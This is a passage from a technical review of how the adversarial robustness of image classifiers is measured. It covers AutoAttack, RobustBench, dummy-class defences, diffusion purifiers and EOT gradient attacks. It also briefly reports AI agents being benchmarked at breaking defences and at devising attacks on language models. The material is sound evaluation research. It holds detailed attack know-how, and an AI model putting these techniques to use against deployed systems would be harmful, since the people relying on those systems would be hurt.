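Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half unmodified and half altered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label different from the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

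| Changes | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic (median of 25 pixels) | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On the images that had become another digit at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD at that budget agreed 0% of the time. The rounded ABS model also scored 0%, and ordinary ABS scored 14%. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but at ε = 0.4 the undefended network again agreed with people more often than every robust one. In further tests, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

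Proofs do not prevent this error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is often wrong for the altered image.

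These results limit how high robust accuracy should be. If changes within ε = 0.3 can turn 21% of digits into another digit, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 79%, because its correct new labels would count as errors. With a sample of 100 images, the true limit could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%. The certified 93.98% is above that range, so that network almost certainly keeps a label that people would reject on some altered images. Raising measured robustness by a few points at ε = 0.3 may therefore make a digit classifier worse.

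*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports a distance of about 0.737, presumably in L∞, between an MNIST training image and the nearest one with a different label. A network can therefore keep the same label within 0.3 of every training image without contradicting any other training label. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the data lack images like their altered ones. Training with shifted and rotated digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

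Photographs have the same problem in principle. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size would fail to recognise the pineapple, while one that responds to some of them could be open to imperceptible attacks. This conflict has little practical effect on most photographs so far, because networks are robust only to much smaller changes.

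## AutoAttack: re-measuring published defences with a fixed set of attacks

The 88% for the MNIST challenge network is credible because many people spent years attacking that one model. Most defences get no such attention, and their designers choose the attack, its step size and its number of steps. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines had overestimated robustness. Their test, AutoAttack, removes the designers' choices by running the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. It gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 published models.

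### Auto-PGD and its step size

PGD normally uses one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that the loss then stops rising after a few steps, usually below the level that a better search reaches, so a run of 1,000 steps may be hardly stronger than a run of 100. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with long steps and shortens them when progress slows. With η for the current step size, each step computes

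u = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)) )

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 · (u − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second goes three quarters of the way to u and adds a quarter of the previous move, which smooths out sudden changes of direction.

At the start, η is 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget in one step. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η in either of two cases:

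- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size η, APGD returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, η starts at 0.6. If 16 or fewer of the first 22 steps increased the loss, η drops to 0.3, and halving at every check would bring it to about 0.005 after step 93. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

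### A loss that rescaling does not affect

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two different losses. The first is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Its gradient is

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓZ_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓZᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. If p_y is almost 1, every weight in this formula is almost 0, and the computer may round them all to exactly 0. A designer can cause this, even by accident, just by making the logits larger. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the labels, but it makes the network look extremely confident.

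The second loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

It is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the ratio stays the same. Take a classifier with three classes, "7", "1" and "9", and an image of a 7:

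| | Original network | All logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "7", "1", "9" | 4, 2, 1 | 400, 200, 100 |
| Probability of "7" | 0.844 | 1 |
| Weights in the cross-entropy gradient | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |

In the second network, the probability of "1" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores it as 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and PGD leaves the image at its starting point. With the DLR loss, PGD runs exactly as it did on the original network.

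On a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Accuracy was 79.67% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 41.16% with the DLR loss. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work again. On another published network, by Pang and colleagues, accuracy was 89.48% after Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the DLR loss.

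The choice of loss also mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84% at the fixed setting that most often did best. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, and changing the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.53%. The C&W attack's loss, which uses the margin between logits, did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%, but on some networks it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did.

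AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which replaces the largest wrong-class logit with the logit of a chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator. The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on MNIST. The DLR loss needs at least three classes and the targeted form at least four, so neither would have helped with the two-class ballot networks whose gradients vanished for the same reason.

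### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks are FAB (fast adaptive boundary) and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as C&W does. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. AutoAttack again tries nine target classes and counts a success if the change is within ε. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the scores closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

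Each of the four attacks, used alone, can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein compared a model's accuracy after each attack with its accuracy after the best attack. The largest differences were 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB did not lower accuracy at all, while Square Attack reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

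### Counting the worst result for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows five invented images, all of which the network labels correctly before the attack.

| Image | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
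| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Under the strongest single attack, 60% of the images are still classified correctly, but only 40% are classified correctly under all four attacks. Square Attack succeeds on an image where the other three fail, even though it looks weak here. Reporting the four accuracies separately, or averaging them, hides this.

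On real models, combining the attacks usually lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best single attack does. The largest difference in the main results for the 49 models is 2.2 points, for a network by Wang and Zhang whose accuracy was 29.10% after FAB and 26.93% after all four attacks. Most of AutoAttack's advantage comes from including at least one attack that works on each model. Once one attack has made the model misclassify an image, the others can skip that image, which saves computation when only the combined result is needed.

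### The re-evaluation

The 49 models came from recent conference papers, and none used randomness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight. For a typical model, the gap was about four points. Talluri (2026) writes in *AUTO-ART*, a literature review combined with testing software, that the overestimates exceed ten points "in most cases", but Croce and Hein's count does not support this.

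AutoAttack failed to lower the published accuracy in only one case, where its result was 0.03 points higher. The original evaluation of that network used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together take at most 1,900.

Some of the drops changed which defence looked best. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the highest reported accuracies were 68.7%, for a network by Zhang and Xu, and 66.9%, for one by Wang and Zhang. AutoAttack reduced these to 36.45% and 26.93%. The standard adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The other two networks were meant to improve on this method, and their reported accuracies were around 20 points higher, but they were less robust.

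Attacks on the nine MNIST networks had a budget of ε = 0.3. The table identifies each network by the first author and year of the paper that proposed it.

| Network | Reported | Best gradient attack | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang (2020) | 96.4% | 94.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Gowal (2019) | 93.9% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Zhang (2019) | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Ding (2020) | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
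| Atzmon (2019) | 97.4% | 94.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Mądry (2018) | 89.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Jang (2019) | 94.6% | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Wong (2020) | 88.8% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Taghanaki (2019) | 64.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Eight networks had accuracies one to seven points lower than reported, and one fell to zero. The network of Jang and colleagues had a reported accuracy five points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues, but scored slightly lower under AutoAttack. The Mądry network is probably the one from the public challenge, since its reported accuracy matches the challenge's entry for PGD with 50 restarts. If so, one automatic run came within half a point of the lowest accuracy achieved in almost four years of public attacks.

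On eight of the nine networks, Square Attack lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than any gradient attack did, which suggests masked gradients. Thresholds like those in the challenge network are a likely cause. An MNIST evaluation that uses only gradient attacks is therefore likely to overstate accuracy under attack by a few points, even for an adversarially trained network.

A verifier had proved that the network in the first row is robust on at least 93.32% of the images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The reported 96.38% was at least 2.4 points too high. For the certified network of Melis and colleagues, AutoAttack's overestimate is at most 0.66 points. Both networks were trained with methods designed to make proofs easy, which may also make the networks easier to attack accurately. These two results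 therefore do not show how close AutoAttack gets to the true robust accuracy of other defences.

Croce and Hein also made a version for randomised defences, which averages each gradient over 20 random draws. It leaves out FAB because FAB stops at the decision boundary, where a slightly different draw can undo the error. Square Attack scores each change by its average effect over 20 draws, which takes longer, so it is limited to 1,000 changes. Seven of the nine reported accuracies for randomised models fell by more than 10 points, one of them from 47.6% to 9.92%.

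### RobustBench

A fixed test also lets researchers rank defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) used AutoAttack to set up public leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The leaderboards cover L∞ and L2 attacks as well as ordinary damage to images, such as noise and blur. The RobustBench site offers the ranked models for download, so other researchers can attack the same networks.

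The leaderboards do not include MNIST or EMNIST. They also exclude defences that make random choices or run a search for each image, because AutoAttack's standard settings are unreliable on such defences. Defense-GAN does both. A high AutoAttack figure for a purifier usually comes from its designers' own test, so the reader has to check whether they attacked the purifier and the classifier together. If they ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then purified the images, they used a pre-generated attack.

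Croce and colleagues invite others to submit adaptive attacks, partly to discourage defences built specifically to resist AutoAttack. Each entry therefore has two figures, the accuracy after AutoAttack and the lowest known accuracy. In 2021, the second-placed CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had figures of 65.88% and 65.87%.

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (September 2026) write in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that adversarial training remains one of the two strongest approaches on CIFAR-10. The largest adversarial training project used 300 million different images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Habibi and colleagues' own network, which contains units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states, kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after the randomised version of AutoAttack. They point out that this result should not be ranked against RobustBench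 figures, which come from the standard version.

### Dummy classes and the limits of a fixed goal

AutoAttack's four attacks use different search methods, but all try to give some other class a higher logit than the correct one. A defence can add harmless classes for the attacks to find. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined networks with 20 outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each real class has a dummy partner, and the network is trained to classify attacked images as the dummy partner of their correct class. At inference, the defence maps each dummy class back to its real class.

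Suppose an attack on an image of a cat lowers the logit for "cat" to 2, leaving "dummy cat" at 5 and "dog" at 4. The attack meets its objective because "cat" no longer has the highest logit, but the defence translates "dummy cat" into "cat", so the final label is correct. To cause a real error, the attack has to get the logit for "dog" above those for both "cat" and "dummy cat".

DAWA therefore pushes down both logits, using the loss

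w · L(correct class) + (1 − w) · L(its dummy)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (Z_correct − Z_dummy)))

L is the cross-entropy after dividing all the logits by the gap between the two largest, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. The weight w directs the attack at whichever of the two logits is higher. If they are equal, each gets half the weight. In the cat example, with c = 2, which is close to the best value in one of the experiments, w is 0.0025, so the attack works almost entirely against "dummy cat".

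Yu and colleagues tested three such defences, which add dummy classes to different forms of adversarial training. The budget was again 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method with dummy classes | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
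| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

AutoAttack overestimated the first defence's accuracy under attack by at least 29 points. DAWA outperformed the whole of AutoAttack in only three steps, so more computing would not have solved the problem. Under AutoAttack, the dummy classes seemed to offer both high clean accuracy and high robustness. Under DAWA, the two methods with the best clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy under attack, and all three methods fell below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has a different architecture.

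Other attacks have beaten AutoAttack without exploiting such an unusual output layer. Talluri cites one called Margin Decomposition, which lowered accuracy further on 16 of 20 defences. It addresses a problem with losses that combine the logits of the correct class and a rival class. If one logit has a much larger gradient than the other, that gradient almost alone determines the attack's direction and can misdirect it. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

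### Signals other than accuracy

A fixed attack may fail without the evaluator noticing, so an evaluator might try to detect failures by watching how the attack proceeds. In August 2026, Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images for each of several networks, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training at ε = 0.1 or 0.2. The records included the loss, the label and how closely the gradient's direction matched the previous step's.

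The average loss curves and gradient directions looked similar for adversarially trained networks whose accuracy after the attack differed widely. A smoothly rising loss and steady gradients are therefore not evidence that a network is robust. The step at which a network first mislabelled each image distinguished the networks better, though this is close to measuring accuracy.

Durgule judged 20 steps to be enough because the loss levelled off before step 20. Croce and Hein's experiments suggest more caution, because PGD with a fixed step size levelled off too early on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Durgule's study used one small architecture and no defence designed to mask gradients, so it does not show whether masking would show up in these recordings.

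Other researchers have tried to estimate robustness without running an attack. Talluri's software includes a measure of how well a network's internal features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth of the time of an attack. The measure agreed with AutoAttack on which of two CIFAR-10 models was more robust for roughly nine pairs out of ten. That may be good enough to choose which models to test first. But the measure has been validated only on convolutional networks, and its agreement with AutoAttack doesn't make it reliable for defences that AutoAttack misjudges.

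### AI agents as attackers

DAWA worked because people had studied one defence and written a loss for it. This makes adaptive evaluation laborious, but AI agents can now do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 75 defences for agents to break. Of these, 24 are simplified versions from a course on evaluating robustness, and 51 use the original research code or somebody else's full implementation.

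An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within that budget. For MNIST, the budget is the usual L∞ distance of 0.3. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. The agent works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to many steps.

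In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent on research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many of the failures were programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. In other cases, the agents failed to deal with masked gradients. One agent replaced a step that had no gradient with the sum of all the pixels, which was useless for the attack.

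The newest scores found are from the conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*.

| Agent | Course versions broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Scores on research code more than doubled between the two Claude models, and coding agents have improved greatly since July 2025, so current agents would probably score well above 37%. The highest possible score is unknown but likely below 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, and a network that keeps more than half its clean accuracy under any attack, as the MNIST challenge network seems to, cannot count as broken. The rule also counts some attacks as failures even though they reveal a serious overestimate. If a defence has 90% clean accuracy and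 a reported 80% under attack, an attack that lowers the 80% to 46% still counts as a failure.

Agents can also develop new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they produced attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing defences.

In the March 2025 tests, the computing for each attempt on a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Getting old code to work was a bigger obstacle. The benchmark's makers selected 211 papers with published code, and most of the programs still did not run after a few hours of work on each. A defence's designers do not have this problem while writing their paper, because their own code runs. They can give it to an agent for a few dollars, so cost is a weak reason for reporting only pre-generated attacks.

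Anyone can verify an agent's success in minutes by measuring how much the agent changed the images and running the defended model on them. A failure is much harder to interpret. The best agent of March 2025 never got 20 of the 51 defences to run properly, so its failure to break them provides no information about their robustness.

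## Diffusion purification: reported accuracy as the attacks were corrected

DiffPure, a purifier for photographs, makes random choices, so RobustBench's rules exclude it. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked the purifier and classifier together, using a version of AutoAttack that averages over the random choices. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, more than adversarial training achieved with the same type of classifier. Attacks using better gradients have since lowered that estimate to about 47%. The figure also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the defender takes a vote over repeated runs.

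### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator. During training, a network sees images with different amounts of random noise and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure uses only the last part of this process:

1. It mixes the input x with noise, computing √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z contains random numbers with a standard deviation of 1.
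2. The diffusion model removes the noise in 100 small steps, drawing some fresh noise at each step.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

In the CIFAR-10 tests α is about 0.90, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, and on that scale the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel, 8/255, becomes 0.063. The noise is then typically about five times as large as that change.

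Adding more noise hides more of the attack, but also more of the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer together as noise is added. They also derive an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original that increases with the noise. In one of their tests, raising the noise level from 7.5% to 10% of the full noising process lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy after a BPDA attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. Both accuracies fall when much more noise is added.

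Like MagNet, DiffPure needs no attacked images for training and works with an existing classifier.

### The original measurement

The 70.64% comes from 512 randomly chosen test images and a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers. The best adversarially trained network of that type without extra training data kept an accuracy of 65.24%. Nie and colleagues give a margin of ±0.39 points, but a different random selection of 512 images could easily move the result by four points in either direction.

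Nie and colleagues also tested a version of their defence that draws noise only at the start and then removes it deterministically. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.79%, but its accuracy after AutoAttack was only 39.86%. They suggest that this version is easier to attack because it has less randomness. Alternatively, the attack's gradients may have worked better on it, in which case the main version's 70.64% was partly due to the attack working poorly.

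### Why a random defence needs averaged gradients

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so a gradient from one run may not suit the next. The attacker therefore tries to increase the average loss over all possible draws. This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. With Tₕ(x′) for the image that the purifier returns on its h-th run, the attacker estimates the gradient from H runs:

gradient ≈ (1/H) · Σₕ ∇J(θ, Tₕ(x′), y)

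PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so noise weakens the attack when it flips signs. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation twice the size of the true gradient. A single run then gives the right sign 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the average of 20 runs does so 99% of the time.

Nie and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 runs. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) measured how much repeated gradient estimates differed for one CIFAR-10 image, and found that the differences kept shrinking until about 64 runs. Averaging takes a lot of compute, since an attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step sends each image through the 100 denoising steps 4,000 times.

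### Gradients through a hundred steps

To compute a gradient, a computer normally stores every intermediate result of the forward calculation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only about 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of graphics memory. There are three common ways around this:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation that runs the purification in reverse. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can spoil it.
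- A surrogate is a shorter purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The attacker computes gradients through the surrogate and then tests the finished image on the real purifier.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step. On the way back, the computer recalculates one step at a time, which takes longer but gives the exact gradient if the recalculation matches the original run.

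Lee and Kim ran PGD on DiffPure twice, changing only how the gradients were computed. Accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with a 20-step surrogate, so the adjoint attack had overestimated DiffPure's accuracy under attack by more than 27 points. Shorter surrogates were less effective, leaving accuracy at 50.12% with ten steps and 62.93% with four. On the version with deterministic denoising, accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients.

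The choice of attack also mattered. With surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. One likely reason is that Auto-PGD keeps returning to the image with the highest loss so far. Against a random defence, that loss may be high only by chance.

Kassis and colleagues used checkpointing and found errors in earlier programs that also used it. In one program, rounding gave the recalculated steps slightly different time values from the original run. These differences built up over the 100 steps until the error was as large as the gradient itself. An earlier evaluation with checkpointing had put DiffPure's accuracy at 62.11%, and the corrected program lowered this to 48.05%.

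All results in the table use CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10. Each finished image goes through the purifier once.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, 20 runs per gradient | adjoint | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | adjoint | 512 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, 100 steps, 20 runs | surrogate | 512 | 63.60% |
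| Lee and Kim | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs | surrogate | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, 10 steps, 128 runs | exact | 256 | 48.05% |

The last two figures agree within the uncertainty of such small samples, which is about six points either way for 256 images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) reported 45.69% for the same classifier and budget, using Auto-PGD with exact gradients and 20 runs. The estimate has changed little since 2023, although better attacks may still lower it. If the attack leaves the undefended classifier with almost no correct answers, as PGD normally does at this budget, the recovered fraction is a third lower than the original result implied.

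The correction also reversed the ranking of diffusion purification and adversarial training. Under PGD, Lee and Kim measured 66.01% accuracy for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, 19 points more than for DiffPure.

DiffPure's accuracy held up much better under L2 attacks. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% with a budget of 0.5 and slightly less noise in the purifier. Accuracy was 79.45% under Lee and Kim's PGD attack with surrogate gradients.

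### One draw, ten attempts or a vote

An attacked image may fool DiffPure on some runs and not on others. If the chance of an error is 10% per run, the chance of at least one error in ten independent runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will then usually succeed, even though a test with one run per image would count the image as correctly classified 90% of the time.

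The defender can also purify the image several times and take the most common label. This helps if the correct label is the most likely one and does harm if a wrong label is. The table shows the expected number of correct labels for 1,000 hypothetical attacked images with two possible labels. The vote uses an odd number of runs, 11, to avoid ties.

| Chance of error per run | Images | Correct on one run | Correct on all of ten runs | Correct by majority of 11 |
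|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 450 | 174 | 500 |
| 40% | 300 | 180 | 2 | 226 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All images | 1,000 | 650 | 176 | 726 |

The same purifier, classifier and attacked images give an accuracy of 65.0%, 17.6% or 72.6%.

Kassis and colleagues measured all three kinds of accuracy for DiffPure with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. They used 256 CIFAR-10 images, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack with exact gradients and up to 100 steps.

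| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 89.06% | 35.16% |
| Any error in ten runs counts | 89.06% (one run) | 17.19% |
| Majority of ten runs | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| Majority of 128 runs | 92.19% | 47.72% |

Each row comes from a separate attack aimed at that row's rule. The attack tested the image at every step and stopped at the first success, so even under the first rule the attacker had up to 100 chances. Lee and Kim tested only finished images, which probably explains much of the difference from their 51.13% for the same type of classifier.

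The clean accuracy in the second row is not a fair baseline because it was measured with one run per image, while under attack an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly in all ten runs. Some unmodified images would also be misclassified at least once in ten runs, so part of the drop from 89.06% to 17.19% comes from this stricter rule rather than the attack.

For the smaller WideResNet-28-10, Kassis and colleagues purified each finished adversarial image 20 times and counted any error as a success for the attacker. Accuracy was 30.86%, compared with 48.05% when they purified each image once, though the two attacks also differed in how many steps they took and how many runs they averaged.

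Averaging does not always help the defender. Du and colleagues combined the classifier's outputs over 50 runs, which raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered accuracy after the attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Their attack had probably made errors more likely than correct answers for many images, as with the 90% group in the invented example.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *DiffHammer* that one run per image understates the risk from repeated submissions. How much this matters depends on the application. A login system can block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can usually keep resending the same picture. The defender's vote takes time. On one A100 graphics processor, purifying a CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds for one run, 6.5 seconds for ten in parallel and 26.5 seconds for 128.

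Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients weakens an attack, because different noise draws can require different changes to the image. They proposed concentrating on the vulnerable runs. When Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients, it lowered accuracy under a majority vote of ten to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for ordinary averaging, a difference of three images out of 256.

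### Smooth changes outside the L∞ budget

Most L∞ attacks alter neighbouring pixels independently, which produces a fine grain that DiffPure's noise can partly cover. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smoother changes by passing the image through a series of small blurring filters, with separate weights for each pixel. The attack adjusts these weights and the image together to cause an error. It has a limit of 0.05 on LPIPS instead of an L∞ budget. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to a person.

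Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy by majority vote over 128 runs was 2.73% with the WideResNet-28-10 and 3.13% with the larger classifier. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy was 0.78%. The attack's changes may exceed the 8/255 budget, so these figures do not lower the estimate at that budget. They do undercut one of the main arguments for purifiers, that they should work against unforeseen kinds of attack.

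*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for another version of DiffPure under the same attack. The paper's own purifier remained much more accurate, including against images prepared for that version of DiffPure.

### What later purifiers keep

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and takes a vote over ten runs. On the WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure in the same study but ten below adversarial training. They tried six surrogates in the attack and reported the result for the most damaging one. None of the six gives the exact gradient, so the figure is still an upper estimate.

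Guidance pulls the purified image towards the input so that less of the picture is lost. GDMP, a purifier from 2022, does this at every denoising step. Lee and Kim compared it with two variants, one without guidance and one that measures similarity with SSIM, a score based on local image structure.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
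| Squared difference (GDMP) | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA the three look equally robust, so a designer would choose SSIM for its clean accuracy. But under the stronger attack, guidance makes the defence much weaker, presumably because the input that guides the purifier contains the attacker's changes.

MimicDiffusion takes guidance further by generating the output entirely from noise and using the input only as a guide. Its reported accuracy after AutoAttack was 92.67% on a WideResNet-28-10. Because the guidance is itself a gradient, an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute unless the programmer requests it. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote of 128 runs and to 2.73% when any wrong prediction counted as a failure.

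Defenders have also tried to make the purifier itself more robust. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers by giving the attacker the exact noise that the purifier will draw. The paper concludes from this test that diffusion purifiers mostly rely on randomness to avoid harmful changes and do little to remove them. It proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learns to remove the changes instead of relying on randomness. A real attacker cannot know noise that the defender draws afresh for each input, so the test is more useful for explaining where the accuracy comes from than for predicting accuracy in use.

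*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, February 2026) removes the randomness from purification. Its purifier searches near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct well after noise has blurred it. It uses the same noise samples every time, and the attacker knows them, so repeated submissions gain nothing and the evaluator does not need EOT. The paper reports significant gains over earlier purifiers, but it tested its own purifier with BPDA. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under surrogate gradients, so a deterministic purifier also needs a test with exact gradients before anyone can compare it with the figures above.

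Du and colleagues ran such tests on two other purifiers with the same classifier and budget. With one, based on a diffusion model with discrete steps, accuracy was 40.20% on a single run, compared with 64.70% under an earlier attack. With the other, which uses a different kind of generative model to move images towards more probable ones, accuracy was 7.84%.

An attack that uses exact gradients can still stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) attacked purifiers for images of web pages with exact gradients, then continued the attack on 20 shop pages and added a restart with Auto-PGD. The continued attack lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15.0. The second figure is very uncertain because the sample was only 20 pages, and its reported interval runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Even so, reporting such a check is more informative than reporting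 the number of steps.

### From digits to photographs

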